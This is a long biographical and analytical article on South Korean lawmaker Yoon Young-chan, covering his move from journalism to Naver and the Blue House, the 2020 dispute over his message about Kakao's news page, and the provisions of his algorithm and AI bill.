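# Yoon Young-chan: from journalist and Naver executive to South Korean lawmaker

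## How did a newspaper reporter come to speak for a president?

Yoon Young-chan (윤영찬), a South Korean politician of the Democratic Party, previously covered politics for the Dong-A Ilbo, a national daily published in Seoul. By 2013 he was directing the news service of Naver, the country's largest internet portal, where he later became a vice president. In 2017 he ran social media for Moon Jae-in's presidential campaign. From that May until January 2019 he was President Moon's senior secretary for public communication, in charge of press relations. He represented Seongnam Jungwon, a constituency just outside Seoul, in the National Assembly from 2020 to 2024.

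The Blue House, or Cheong Wa Dae, is the office of South Korea's president, and under Moon it was also the president's workplace. A president serves a single five-year term and can appoint senior secretaries without a parliamentary confirmation hearing. Two parties dominate national politics. The centre-left Democratic Party is the party of Moon, Yoon and Lee Jae-myung, who became president in 2025. Its conservative rival, now called the People Power Party, was the Saenuri Party in 2013, when it held the presidency under Park Geun-hye.

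### From the Dong-A Ilbo to Naver

The Dong-A Ilbo is one of South Korea's three big conservative dailies, along with the Chosun Ilbo and the JoongAng Ilbo. Its political reporters get to know the people who run the parties. Later press accounts of Yoon mention his job there and the people he met through it, rather than any particular story he broke.

Yoon joined Naver as readers were moving to it from newspapers like the one he left. Sonho Kim of the Korea Press Foundation gives figures for 2016, near the end of Yoon's time at Naver, in the South Korean section of the Reuters Institute's annual survey of news habits. In a given week, 13 percent of respondents read the Dong-A Ilbo in print and 66 percent used Naver's news pages. About 45 percent named Naver as their main source of news, while the share naming the Dong-A's website rounded to zero.

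Korean portals buy news from publishers. Naver and its smaller rival Daum, which merged with the chat-app company Kakao in 2014, copy articles into their own databases as publishers release them and show them on their own pages. A Chosun Ilbo story therefore appears on Naver and Daum as well as the paper's own site, and Korean readers can follow the news without visiting a newspaper's site. The Dissolve's *how korea reads the news* contrasts this with Google, which neither pays the publishers nor takes money from them.

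A portal must admit a publisher before the publisher's articles can reach that reader there. From 2015, Naver and Daum left this decision to a joint body they had set up, the Committee for the Evaluation of News Partnership, on which representatives of industry and media associations judged applicants against a set of ethical standards. The system underwent an overhaul in early 2026, and the Reuters Institute's *South Korea* notes that a place on a portal directly affects an outlet's traffic, influence and advertising income. Under confidential terms, admitted publishers received fees that came to tens of millions of dollars a year across the industry.

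During Yoon's years at Naver, human editors did much of the work of choosing which of the day's articles went where most people would see them. Kim reports in the 2018 edition of *South Korea* that their choices had drawn complaints of bias and occasional manipulation, and that Naver had told a conference that algorithms would soon make all the recommendations. The company also promised to open those algorithms to public scrutiny.

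Politicians care most about where portals place the news, because a speech can be in every newspaper in the country and still go largely unread if it misses the portals' main pages. A commentary in Asia Economy argues that accusations of bias never let up during elections and parliamentary audits because any news produces winners and losers, and the losers blame the portal. If this means the complaints are empty, it seems to me only partly right, since a portal can also be biased, but it does explain why the complaints come from whichever side is doing badly. Asia Economy's *Yoon Seok-yeol Search Shows Ahn Cheol-soo and Yoo Seung-min* reports that in 2023, with the conservatives back in power, their policy chief, Park Dae-chul, protested that a Naver search for President Yoon Suk Yeol turned up a string of critical articles.

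The quarrel grew worse because the newspapers depended on Naver for readers while losing advertisers to it. According to Kim's 2017 edition, Naver took in US$2.7 billion in advertising in 2016, compared with US$1.5 billion for all newspapers and US$1.1 billion for the terrestrial broadcasters.

These grievances had already come together in the summer of 2013. Naver had held more than 70 percent of the search market since 2011, and critics accused it of steering people towards its own services. Global Voices gave the example of a search for "lung cancer". Naver showed its own encyclopaedia first and then paid advertisements for hospitals, while Google put Wikipedia first. The Chosun, the JoongAng and Yoon's old paper, the Dong-A, complained loudest. The blogger Lee Jeong Hwan suspected that the papers had a commercial motive, because they wanted to charge for news online and could hardly do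 so while Naver offered it for free.

The conservative Saenuri Party was meanwhile planning several bills to regulate Naver. The same rules would have applied to Daum, whose pages leaned somewhat to the left, so the conservatives stood to gain leverage over both portals. The Democratic Party had at first criticized Naver's market power, but by that summer its representatives were arguing that existing fair-trade law was enough and that the conservatives really wanted to control online media.

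Yoon was then director of the media service department at NHN, the company that ran Naver. According to Asia Today's *NHN's news director tries to contact Saenuri Party leadership* (2013), a Saenuri official said on 31 July that Yoon had phoned a member of the party's leadership, "K", to propose dinner. K declined, citing an ongoing parliamentary inspection. The official added that Yoon, who had never called before, was trying to reach every lawmaker in the leadership, drawing on his years as a political journalist.

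The story relies on one unnamed official of the party that was preparing the bills, and the article is hostile to Yoon throughout, so its account of his motives deserves some caution. Inviting a politician to dinner is also fairly ordinary lobbying. The article's passing description of his job is more useful. Asia Today calls Yoon the decision-maker for Naver's news search and news service, and complains that he avoided publishers who wanted to meet him. He left them to the External Relations Team. Its head, Han Jong-ho, a former reporter at another daily, the Munhwa Ilbo, also represented Naver in broadcasts, debates and press conferences.

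Public affairs at a portal thus meant dealing with publishers who wanted better terms and lawmakers who wanted new rules, and Naver gave much of that work to former journalists. If the Saenuri official was right, Yoon was in the awkward position of having the most say over Naver's news while also telephoning politicians about the laws that would govern it. Newspapers usually try to keep those two jobs apart, because a politician who has just done the company a favour may expect better coverage in return.

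### The campaign and the Blue House

Moon won a snap election on 9 May 2017, after the Constitutional Court had removed Park Geun-hye from office. Yoon had left Naver and headed the campaign's social media division, as Kim Rahn reported in *Law professor to spearhead prosecution reform* (2017). That post comes closest to explaining how a former reporter came to speak for a president. Yoon had learned what reporters want from working at newspapers and how news travels online from working at Naver, but the campaign brought him into Moon's circle just as Moon was filling a new administration. Moon had to do this quickly because there was no transition period, and the appointments began within a day or two of the vote.

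On 11 May the president's chief of staff, Im Jong-seok, announced the first group of senior secretaries, which included Yoon. The headlines focused on Cho Kuk, a law professor who took over civil affairs, a post that former prosecutors had usually held. Lee Sung-won, in *President Moon names scholars as key aides for civil, personnel affairs* (2017), reports that Yoon held his first press briefing straight after the announcement, to name Hong Nam-ki as head of the Office of Government Policy Coordination. English-language reports translate Yoon's title as chief press secretary, senior secretary for public affairs or senior secretary for public relations, all of which refer to the same post.

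Yoon's post was separate from that of spokesman. The following Tuesday he announced that Park Soo-hyun, a former lawmaker who had spoken for Moon during the campaign, would be the Blue House's chief spokesman. The Korea Post lists Park as one of three public relations aides who completed the team. Yoon still briefed reporters himself, particularly on appointments, but as the senior communications official he was responsible for more than answering daily questions.

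One visible project of Yoon's time in office was the petition page that the Blue House opened on its website on 19 August 2017. Anyone could post a petition anonymously, supporters signed with a social media account, and the government had to give an official answer to any petition that gathered more than 200,000 signatures within 30 days (Lee Hyo-jin, 2022). Shortly before the page closed in May 2022, at the end of Moon's term, the Blue House counted 1.11 million petitions and 230 million signatures, according to Lee Ji-eun in *Over 1.11 Million Posts on Cheong National Petitions in 5 Years*. It had given 284 answers, about one for every 3,900 petitions.

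Lee Hyo-jin credits the platform to the Moon government as a whole, and its launch date does not show that Yoon created it. His experience as a portal executive may still have influenced it, since the subject fell within his field. The page used a count of clicks in place of an editor's judgement and let the government talk to citizens without going through a newspaper. It ran for another 40 months after he left.

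Yoon left after about 20 months. On 8 January 2019 Moon replaced him, Im and the senior secretary for political affairs, Han Byung-do. Malay Mail (2019) described the reshuffle as an attempt to raise approval ratings amid economic trouble and a spying scandal. A former inspector, Kim Tae-woo, had claimed that the presidential office illegally spied on civilians, politicians and former officials. The office denied it, but Moon's rating in the weekly Realmeter poll fell for four weeks running, to a record low of 45.9 percent.

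The Korea Post, in a report from the news agency Yonhap, traces Kim Tae-woo's allegations as high as Im and mentions Yoon only as one of the departing aides. The scandal therefore explains the timing of the reshuffle better than it explains why Yoon was included, although a communications chief is an obvious person to replace when ratings fall. His successor, Yoon Do-han, was also a journalist, from the broadcaster MBC.

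### Portal staff in government

In September 2020, Park Sung-joong, a People Power Party lawmaker, argued that appointing the former head of a portal's news service to run the president's communications had been suspect from the start. Yoon was by then in parliament, and a photographer had just caught him telling an aide to summon Kakao over its news page. In a radio interview that Kim Yeon-ju reports in *Possibility of Public Opinion Manipulation Through Portals Is Being Confirmed*, Park said Yoon had been vice president of Naver, full-time vice chairman of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, social media director of Moon's campaign and senior secretary at the Blue House. A Kakao vice president, Jung Hye-seung, had also joined the Blue House, as new media secretary. Park said the Blue House would not have brought in such people without a reason.

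Any presidential office wants people who understand how the public gets its news, and in 2017 the public got it from portals, so there is an innocent reason for hiring a Naver executive. To show manipulation, Park needed evidence that someone at Naver or Kakao had moved a story because the Blue House asked. In the interview, he instead inferred it from the tone of Yoon's message, because he thought only a person with practice would write like that.

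Still, there was a conflict of interest even without proof of abuse. Yoon's job was to win favorable attention for the president, and the people who arranged the country's most-read news pages had until recently been his colleagues. Readers could not have told from the page whether he had called them, and an editor might have done a former superior a favor without being pressured. That is a reason to have rules for such moves, such as a waiting period or a record of contacts.

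Both parties also share this problem. The conservative president Lee Myung-bak had hired his new media secretary, Kim Cheol-gyun, from the IT industry. In 2021, Moon's Blue House appointed another person with a Naver background, Ko Ju-hee, a former head of the company's news partnership team, as director of its digital communication centre, according to Asia Economy's *Cheong, Secretary Vacancy Appointment*. A year later, the incoming conservative president, Yoon Suk Yeol, made Naver's director of external cooperation, Lee Sang-yeop, his digital communication secretary, according to Asia Economy's *Yoon Adds 20 More Presidential Office Secretary-Level Appointments*. If hiring from a portal is evidence of a plot to manipulate the news, the same accusation applies to Park's own party, which made such a hire within two years.

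More people have moved from Naver into government under Lee Jae-myung, and into more senior jobs. Han Seong-sook, Naver's first female chief executive, became minister for small businesses and startups in 2025, and Lee nominated her as prime minister in June 2026. Choi Hwi-young, who had run NHN's domestic business, became culture minister. Asia Economy's *Minister Choi Hwi-young and Former AI Chief Ha Jung-woo Also from Naver* reports that Ha, from Naver's cloud division, became the first senior secretary for AI and future planning. It says he resigned in April 2026 to run in a parliamentary by-election in Busan and lost.

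In *The 'Naver Group' Emerges as the Core of the National AI Strategy* (2026), the Edaily reporters Lee So-hyun and Yoon Jung-hoon distinguish sharply between these appointments and the earlier ones. They write that Yoon Young-chan and Jung Hye-seung did "message management", whereas President Lee's appointees design and carry out national policy on AI, industry and content. This is a fair description of the posts. Naver has also changed in the meantime. Politicians once valued and feared it for its news pages, and now they also want it for its AI. Its hold on news has weakened a little. Digital Today (2026) reports that 66.5 percent of adults used portal news in a given week in 2025, the lowest share since the Korea Press Foundation began asking in 2017.

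But Yoon's smaller job was not necessarily safer. His connection to Naver was sensitive because he worked on messages, and Naver carried them. The worry about the later appointees is regulation and public money. When Lee nominated Choi in July 2025, the conservative politician Ahn Cheol-soo posted a complaint headed "Naver Again?", which Asia Economy quotes in *Ahn Cheolsoo Criticizes Appointment of Hwiyoung Choi as Minister of Culture*. Defenders answer that results matter more than background, and Choi Seong-jin, who heads the Startup Growth Institute, calls it natural for successful people from innovative companies to take public office.

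One defence of the Naver alumni comes close to supporting the critics' case. Choi Jae-bung, a professor at Sungkyunkwan University, told the same two reporters in *A culture that values "performance and diversity"* that the alumni would achieve enough if they helped Korean companies compete in AI and shielded the industry from unnecessary regulation. In 2013, when Yoon was outside the government, a Saenuri official accused him of seeking much the same thing for Naver at a dinner.

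## How did Yoon win a seat, and why did a message about Kakao cause a dispute?

After leaving the Blue House in January 2019, Yoon spent fifteen months courting voters in Seongnam Jungwon. He had never run for public office. His opponent in the general election of 15 April 2020 was Shin Sang-jin of the Future United Party (renamed the People Power Party that September), who had represented the constituency for four terms. Yoon won by 65,947 votes to 50,315. Hwang Jin-young of Asia Economy, citing National Election Commission figures, reported their shares as 54.6 and 41.6 percent.

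The election went well for people who had worked for Moon, whose approval rating was 57 percent in a Gallup Korea poll the week before. Thirty of his former aides ran and 19 won, including all four former senior secretaries. But Park Soo-hyun, Moon's first spokesman, narrowly lost in South Chungcheong province.

Hwang expected the winners to link the Blue House and the ruling party. The opposition was suspicious of these close ties, especially in Yoon's case, because he joined the Science and ICT committee, which oversees portals, telecoms, broadcasting and AI. As a committee member, the former Naver vice president had a say in the laws that governed both Naver and Kakao.

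### The photograph of 8 September 2020

The larger parties in the National Assembly take turns giving formal speeches on dates known in advance. Lee Nak-yeon, then leader of the Democratic Party, spoke on Monday 7 September 2020. Joo Ho-young, the People Power Party's floor leader, spoke the next day.

Yoon was in the chamber that Tuesday when an aide messaged him on Telegram with a screenshot, commenting that Joo's speech had gone straight onto the main page. Yoon told the aide to protest strongly to Kakao. He then wrote, "Kakao is too much. Tell them to come in," meaning to the National Assembly. Most reports identify the page as that of Daum, the portal Kakao then ran, although some photo captions mention the news service inside the KakaoTalk app.

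A press photographer photographed the exchange on Yoon's screen. This happens fairly often in the chamber, where dozens of cameras follow the lawmakers. Kang's *Yoon-Kwon Seongdong, "Internal Criticism Party Leader" Text Controversy* mentions Yoon's case alongside one from July 2022, when photographers captured a People Power Party leader reading a message in which President Yoon Suk Yeol disparaged the party's chairman.

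The Science and ICT committee met the same afternoon. Three of its People Power Party members, Park Sung-joong, Park Dae-chul and Heo Eun-ah, read out a statement in front of the meeting room. They said the message revealed why the Blue House had sent Yoon to the Assembly, and demanded his removal from the committee. The party's members then walked out, and at about seven in the evening the chair, Park Kwang-on of the Democratic Party, declared a recess with bills still to review, according to Jo, Kim and Boo in *People Power Party demands 'Yoon's replacement on Science and Technology Committee'*.

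Before the session ended, Yoon told the committee that he had monitored Kakao's main page during Lee's speech on Monday and had seen no article about it. He said he had not complained because he regarded the choice as editorial freedom. But on Tuesday Joo's speech appeared almost at once, with the full text, so he told his staff to find out why coverage of the two scheduled speeches had differed so much. He also said that he was free to express his opinions and that he regretted the opposition's attempt to turn the matter into a political fight.

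A Kakao official contradicted him, saying in Asia Economy's *Lee Nak-yeon's Speech Also Featured on Main... Kakao Shows Reluctance* that Lee's speech had also appeared on the main page and that Kakao disclosed its records of which articles appeared there. The official also said that AI edited the news without any human intervention.

### Pressure or a question about fairness

If Kakao's record was right, the unequal treatment Yoon described did not happen. He may still have been honest about what he saw, because the articles on a portal's main page change through the day and someone who looks at the wrong moment will miss one. But Kakao disclosed its records, so his office could have checked them before he told anyone to protest.

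Seol Hoon, a fellow Democratic Party lawmaker, later described the complaint more mildly. Lim Juhyung reports in *Seolhun* that Seol had heard from Yoon that the two speeches had not received equal weight. This is consistent with Kakao's reply, since two articles can both reach the main page but stay there for very different lengths of time. However, Yoon had told the committee that the article about Lee had not appeared.

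The wording of the messages also counts against him. Yoon said he had asked his staff to look into a difference, but neither message contained a question. In them he ordered a protest and a summons, and because he sat on the committee that writes the rules for Kakao, the company could see that it would be wise to please him. His remark about editorial freedom does not help him either, because the same freedom that allowed Kakao to leave Lee's speech off the page on Monday allowed it to put Joo's on the page on Tuesday.

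Lawmakers who oversee portals may reasonably ask why a portal treats two parties differently, and Yoon did not tell his aide to have Joo's speech taken down. But he could have raised the matter in front of the opposition at that afternoon's committee meeting, where he was questioning the science minister, Choi Ki-young. Kakao could then have answered with its records. He chose instead to call the company in privately, so "pressure" seems the better description, even if he sincerely believed that the page was unfair.

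The opposition also claimed that the ruling party had long been manipulating the portals. Kim Yeon-ju reports that Park Sung-joong, in his radio interview about Yoon's portal background, credited Yoon with "some success" so far. The screenshot suggests otherwise, because if Yoon had been able to decide what Daum showed, his aide would not have found Joo's speech on the main page.

Lee Jung-hyun, a former Saenuri Party lawmaker, compared the case to his own. In 2014, under Park Geun-hye, he held the presidential communications post that Yoon later held under Moon. After the ferry Sewol sank that April, he telephoned the news director of KBS, the public broadcaster, to object that its reports made the Coast Guard look responsible, and asked him to wait until things had settled down. The special committee investigating the disaster reported Lee to prosecutors in 2016 for interfering with broadcast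 programming, and his fine of 10 million won (about US$8,500) became final in January 2020. That September, he told the magazine Monthly Chosun that if he was guilty, members of the government and ruling party should be guilty "for the same issue", according to Kim Seul-gi's *Lee Jeong-hyun*.

The two cases differ in ways that would matter to a court. Lee spoke directly to the head of KBS's news and asked for a change in its coverage. The photograph of Yoon's phone shows an instruction to an aide rather than a call to Kakao, and the instruction does not specify what Kakao was supposed to do about the article. The case against Lee also rested on Korean law's protection of broadcast programming. Daum was not a broadcaster, so prosecutors would have needed a different offence for Yoon.

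Lee had a better point about conduct. Both men had run a president's communications, and when they disliked a news item, both went privately to the organisation that carried it, which had reason to fear them. Anyone who thinks Lee's call was wrong should also be uneasy about Yoon's message, whether or not it broke a law.

### Does it help that an algorithm chose?

Kakao's answer about AI suggested that Yoon had nobody to pressure. Jin Joong-kwon, a former professor at Dongyang University, joked about this on Facebook, writing that the Moon government was now trying to fight artificial intelligence and that he fully supported calling AI before the Assembly. According to Lim Juhyung's *Yoon Young-chan on 'News Control' Controversy*, Jin added that South Korea would be the first country to recognise a machine as a person.

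The joke depends on the fact that an algorithm has no legal personality in South Korea. Choi (2017) notes this in *Legal Research for Digital Society (Ⅴ)*, a study of how legislation might keep algorithms neutral. An algorithm cannot be a party to a contract, and no court can punish it. The company that runs it is therefore responsible when it places an article badly, so Yoon addressed his complaint to the right party.

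Seol Hoon excused Yoon by saying he did not seem to have fully understood that AI was editing portal news. This is possible even though Yoon had once run Naver's news service. He had left the company by the spring of 2017, and Naver introduced its automated system, AiRS, in September 2018, according to Asia Economy's desk column *Naver and 'Deus Ex Machina'*. Still, it is awkward that someone whose job was to oversee portals did not know this. Seol's excuse also shares the weakest part of Kakao's reply, the assumption that a page edited by AI cannot be unfair.

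Naver made the same assumption. When asked whether its news was biased, it answered "absolutely not", saying that no human judgement entered into the selection. The columnist calls this half true and cites an Amazon recruiting system that gave male applicants higher scores because it had learned from ten years of the company's hiring data, in which most of the people were men. A news page could also become biased without anyone intending it. If an algorithm promotes whatever readers click on, it will favour the party whose supporters click most, even if everyone at the portal votes for the other party.

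The columnist also quotes Cassie Kozyrkov, Google's chief decision scientist, who says that AI cannot correct its own prejudices and that people have to do it. If she is right, it is strange for a portal to boast of "no human intervention", since that might mean only that nobody was checking.

Automation leaves an editor less room to favour a politician, because the system applies the same rules to every article. Shin, Hameleers and colleagues (2022), in *Countering Algorithmic Bias and Disinformation and Effectively Harnessing the Power of AI*, accept that algorithmic filtering may be more impartial, and so possibly fairer, but they warn of systematic discrimination, limited transparency and vague accountability. Kakao's answer was therefore good evidence that no editor had pushed Joo's speech onto the page to help the conservatives. It was not evidence that the rules were fair, because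 Kakao had disclosed where articles appeared without explaining why the system put them there.

Park Sung-joong complained that Google had disclosed how its algorithms ranked news while the Korean portals had disclosed only part of theirs, and he asked them to reveal more without giving away trade secrets. He was in the opposition, and his complaint was an attack on the government. By May 2021 the Democratic Party had its own disclosure bill. Ahn Cheol-soo, who led a small centrist party, said the bill was meant to make articles praising Moon more visible, and compared it to the era of the military ruler Chun Doo-hwan. Kang's *Ahn Cheol-soo "Ruling Party's Portal Bill Reminds Me of Jeon Du-hwan Era"* reports that the Democratic lawmaker Kim Nam-guk told Ahn to start by studying algorithms. Politicians on both sides seem to have feared disclosure mainly when their rivals demanded it.

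The Democratic Party soon proposed that portals stop choosing which news to show. Under the plan, described in Kyunghyang Shinmun's *Democratic Party to Officially Promote the End of News Editing* (2021), readers would pick the outlets whose news they saw. Naver reportedly agreed, while Daum preferred to wait for a social consensus. The plan would have addressed Yoon's complaint about unequal placement by making each reader responsible for their own page. Yoon later wrote a broader bill on algorithms and AI.

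Kakao kept its algorithm and brought in outsiders to advise on it. In April 2023 Kakao announced that it had expanded its media advisory body into a nine-member News Transparency Committee, which included professors of communication and would publish its minutes. The first meeting discussed how to show readers a wider variety of articles. People had to choose that editorial aim, even if software then selected the articles. Kakao has since separated Daum from the rest of its business. In May 2026 the portal was preparing to pass to Upstage, an AI startup, and become an "AI portal", according to Lee (2026), in *Daum Operator AXZ Faces Internal Turmoil Ahead of Upstage Takeover*.

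### The apology and the calls for Yoon to resign

On 9 September Lee Nak-yeon told the Supreme Council of Yoon's party that Yoon and several other lawmakers were making remarks that worried the public, and urged members to be careful. That afternoon Yoon apologised on Facebook for failing to keep a strict attitude and use appropriate language. "I am sorry. It is my fault," he wrote. He said that in the messages he had been asking whether the portal had treated the two speeches fairly. Two days later Seol Hoon said that Yoon had been wrong, but that the apology and the reprimand had settled the matter.

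People Power Party members of the Science and ICT committee had already said that Yoon should give up his parliamentary seat, depending on what investigators found. On 11 September they asked the Speaker, Park Byeong-seok, to remove him from the committee, arguing that he had violated the articles of the lawmakers' code of ethics on dignity, integrity and abuse of authority. Kim Seong-won, the party's senior deputy floor leader, filed a separate request for disciplinary action.

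By then the party was calling the affair "Druwa Gate", from a slang form of "come in". Its spokesperson Bae Hyun-jin also used "Drukgate", a pun on Druking, the online name of a blogger convicted of rigging comments on Naver's news pages to help Moon's side. Lim Chun-han reports in *People Power Party* that Bae promised to pursue the matter in that year's parliamentary audit and asked why the many articles about Yoon had already disappeared from the portal's front page. Similar reasoning had got Yoon into trouble three days earlier, when he took the absence of an article as a sign that something was wrong.

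On 15 September the party's special committee on portal fairness, which included lawyers and media experts, held its first meeting. Its chair, Kim Ki-hyun, called Yoon's conduct an "act of national disorder" and said it could not have been a one-off. The committee planned its own inquiry and a criminal complaint against Yoon, according to Lim Chun-han in *People Power Party's 'Portal Fairness Countermeasure Special Committee'*.

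Yoon stayed on the Science and ICT committee and kept his seat until the parliamentary term ended in 2024.

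## What did Yoon do on the Science and ICT committee, and what would the AI bill have required?

The opposition had wanted Yoon off the Science and ICT committee because it wrote the rules for the industry he came from. He stayed and sponsored at least two bills that would have affected Naver. One concerned the fees that content companies pay to use Korean telecoms networks. The other, his Bill on Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence, would have placed duties on companies that make AI or build services on it.

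### Network fees

Online videos reach viewers in South Korea over networks that Korean telecoms companies maintain. Korean content companies pay to use these networks under contracts, but some foreign ones do not. Foreign companies accounted for 78.6 percent of the traffic from the ten busiest sites in the second quarter of 2021. Shin & Kim's *Policy and Law Report Vol.112* (2021), a law firm's digest of new legislation, takes this figure from a bill by Kim Sang-hee, a Democratic Party lawmaker. Her bill would have required companies to sign a network contract when the other side properly asked for one.

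By October 2022 there were seven such bills, and Yoon's was the most recent, since it had the highest number. *October Week 4: Kakao, Network Fees, Parliamentary Audit*, by the Money Today reporter Seo Jin-wook (2022), lists all seven. The sponsors also included Park Sung-joong of the People Power Party, who had demanded Yoon's removal from the committee two years earlier.

Google and Netflix told the committee that month that they had invested heavily in networks and already paid a fair price. Google Korea's president, Kim Kyung-hoon, said a compulsory fee might force the company to change how it operated, which some took as a hint that users would end up paying. YouTube had been urging people to sign a petition by the group Open Net against the bills. Google Korea had given Open Net 1.36 billion won, according to the Democratic lawmaker Byun Jae-il. The streaming site Twitch had lowered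 its video quality. Seo reports that the campaign had made the committee more cautious, but that lawmakers of both parties were still angry enough that the committee might take up the bills.

A fee on foreign companies would have suited Naver, Yoon's former employer, whose founder, Lee Hae-jin, had complained to parliament the year before that such companies were getting a free ride. But the proposal's six other sponsors came from more than one party, so Yoon's Naver connection is hardly needed to explain it.

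### The algorithm and AI bill

Yoon and eleven other lawmakers introduced the algorithm and AI bill on 24 November 2021. They noted that people often use services that depend on algorithms without knowing it. Such services can suit customers better and save companies money, but a company that applies algorithms as it pleases may restrict its customers' rights or discriminate against them. South Korea already had a framework law on "intelligent informatisation", but the sponsors thought AI needed a more specific one.

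The bill was also meant to help the industry. The government would have had to draw up policies for developing and spreading the technology (Article 7) and could have funded companies that turned research into products (Article 12). All AI businesses would have had general duties, with heavier duties for "high-risk" AI. A committee under the prime minister would have decided the basic principles for high-risk AI (Article 15).

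The bill distinguished developers, whose business is making algorithms and AI, from companies that use this technology to provide a service, usually called deployers in English. If a bank buys a program that scores loan applications, the software company is the developer, the bank is the deployer and the applicant is the user. A portal that writes its own news algorithm is both developer and deployer.

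BSA, a lobby whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Oracle, made the most detailed criticism of the bill. In comments to Yoon's office and the committee in April 2022, it acknowledged that the definitions clearly separated developers from deployers, but complained that later articles gave both the same responsibilities (BSA, 2022). In the bank's case, the software company never sees the applicant's file, so it cannot explain why the program rejected the application.

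This is a good point, though also a convenient one for BSA, whose members sell software to other businesses. The bank has the applicant's file but may not know how the program weighs what is in it. If the law requires an explanation only from the bank, as BSA wanted, the applicant may get a poor one unless the bank can get a better one from its supplier.

### Would payroll software in a hospital be high-risk?

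Under Article 2, AI was high-risk if it had a significant effect on the protection of people's lives, physical safety and fundamental rights, and also fell into one of several listed categories. BSA thought one category, "AI related to human life", was so broad that it could cover anything from medical care to personnel management. It asked for a definition with two conditions that both had to be met, so that a harmless program, such as one that calculates salaries, would not become high-risk just because a hospital used it.

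Yoon's text already had two conditions, however. Read loosely, "related to human life" might cover everything a hospital does, including its payroll software. But the software would also need a significant effect on life, safety or fundamental rights, and calculating a nurse's pay does not normally have one. Yoon's definition would therefore probably have excluded it. Ten months later, commenting on a very similar definition in another lawmaker's bill, BSA (2023) treated the conditions as cumulative and gave payroll software as an example of what they excluded.

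BSA's definition would have excluded the payroll program more plainly, because it covered only AI that might cause "direct and substantial" harm. The two definitions could have led to different results for software that plans nurses' shifts. A bad plan can leave an intensive care ward short of staff at night, which is a significant effect on patients' safety, so Yoon's definition would probably have covered the software. Under BSA's, the hospital could have argued that the risk was indirect, since a manager approves the plan and can call in more nurses. A program that decides which emergency patient a doctor sees first would have been high-risk under both.

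BSA was still right that the category was vague. A company has to know before it releases a product whether the heavier duties apply, and it would have had trouble judging that from the phrase "related to human life."

### Remedies and ethics committees

Some duties applied regardless of risk. Article 5 required developers and deployers to protect users' rights fairly and to actively remedy any harm, and Article 6 required them to take measures to protect and compensate users. BSA accepted that harmed users needed a remedy, but wanted to limit the Article 5 duty to deployers of high-risk AI and delete Article 6's compensation clause. The clause did not explain when compensation was due, and BSA argued that ordinary liability law, which applies to any technology, was enough.

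That argument works best when victims can prove what went wrong, but people treated unfairly by an algorithm often can't, because the company holds the evidence. The bill would have partly addressed this by letting users of high-risk AI request the relevant material (Article 19) and sue for damages (Article 20). It would also have created a mediation committee for disputes about algorithms and AI (Article 23).

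The bill also required companies above a size to be set by government decree to have an internal ethics committee. Smaller companies and research bodies could set one up voluntarily under Article 33. BSA did not object to the compulsory committees, but it wanted to delete a paragraph about yearly investigations and reports because, it said, such committees usually review a project from its start and throughout its life. It also asked who the reports were for, which was a fair question because the paragraph did not require anyone to publish them. The rest of the objection seems excessive, since the paragraph allowed but did not require a committee to investigate and report.

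An obvious weakness of an internal committee is that the company chooses and pays its members. Kakao at least promised to publish the minutes of its News Transparency Committee.

### Duties and rights for high-risk AI

Article 17 would have placed extra duties on developers. They would have needed a risk management system, human supervision of the AI and stronger cybersecurity, and would have had to tell users how the algorithm worked and that AI was handling the task. BSA complained mostly that the bill didn't specify what a risk management system should include, how much supervision was enough, or what level of security was required. BSA also objected that users would be told twice that they were dealing with AI, because Article 18 already required deployers to tell them.

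The bill would have required developers to provide certain information, but the Korean wording can be read as information "for" users or information "about" them. BSA read it the second way and asked for the requirement to be removed, because a developer that licenses its software to other companies knows little about their customers. The first reading fits a safety law better, and it makes BSA's objection much weaker.

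Article 19 would have given users of high-risk AI the right to an explanation and the right to object or refuse. They could also have asked the company for material to check whether an algorithm had treated them unfairly. BSA noted that the bill did not explain how a user was to object or refuse. For the loan applicant, a right to refuse could have meant that the bank had to have a person look at the application, or only that the applicant was free to go to another bank.

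BSA's redraft replaced the right to object with a right to ask the deployer to reconsider an unfavourable decision, which was narrower but easier to apply. Users could still have refused processing by high-risk AI. One of BSA's proposed exceptions would have weakened the article badly by excusing deployers from answering a request if doing so exposed their "sensitive or proprietary information". Most companies regard their algorithms as such information, so they could have rejected almost any request that mattered.

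These rights probably would not have helped Yoon with his own complaint about Kakao's news page in September 2020. A news page does not endanger anyone's life or body, so it would have counted as high-risk only if a reader could show that it significantly affected a fundamental right and that it fit one of the listed categories. Otherwise only the general duties would have applied, including the duty to have an internal ethics committee if the portal was large enough.

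### A copyright exception that the software industry liked

Training an AI system usually involves copying large numbers of texts or images, many of them under copyright. Article 14 would have allowed this when the purpose was to extract patterns and produce new information or value, as long as the copying went no further than necessary and nobody was using the works to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in them. The article would have let a company copy a thousand novels to study sentence structure with a program, but not to offer the novels to readers.

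BSA strongly supported this and suggested only a small clarification, that the copying be for computational analysis. It pointed to similar exceptions in the European Union, Japan and Singapore, and argued that legal certainty would encourage innovation.

Authors and publishers had less to gain, because the exception did not require anyone to pay them. Newspapers would have had particular reason to worry, because portals already hold years of their articles and could have argued that Article 14 let them train AI on those articles. Yoon had been a journalist before he joined Naver, and this part of his bill favoured portals over newspapers. In June 2023, about a year and a half after the bill was introduced, another lawmaker proposed amending the Copyright Act to say when automated analysis of protected works was lawful, according to Shin & Kim's *Major AI Bills and Policy Trends* (2023).

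BSA also objected to Articles 8 and 9, which let the science minister set technical standards. Standards unique to South Korea could make it harder for foreign companies to sell there and for Korean companies to sell abroad. BSA wanted the government to adopt standards from the International Organization for Standardization instead, and the bill already required the minister to cooperate with that body.

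### The merged bill and the other Yoon

In February 2023 a subcommittee of the Science and ICT committee approved a single text combining seven AI bills. *Legislative Trends on AI Fairness, Accountability, Transparency and Ethics* (Park So-young, 2023), a paper for the National Assembly Research Service, lists all seven, two of which had sponsors named Yoon.

Yoon Young-chan introduced the Bill on Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence. On 7 December 2022, Yoon Doo-hyun of the People Power Party introduced the bill to promote the AI industry and secure trust in AI. The merged bill had almost the same title as Yoon Doo-hyun's, so it is easy to credit it to the wrong man. The two had also introduced bills on the same day in November 2021, when Yoon Doo-hyun proposed a law on online platforms, with rules on the transparency of search results and advertising.

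The substance of the merged bill also came more from Yoon Doo-hyun. BSA understood that his bill would be the foundation of the merged bill, and both followed the principle "allow first, regulate later". Under this principle, companies may research AI and release products without waiting for permission, and the state steps in only if a problem appears. High-risk AI was a partial exception in Yoon Doo-hyun's bill, which required companies to tell users about it in advance and take steps to make it trustworthy.

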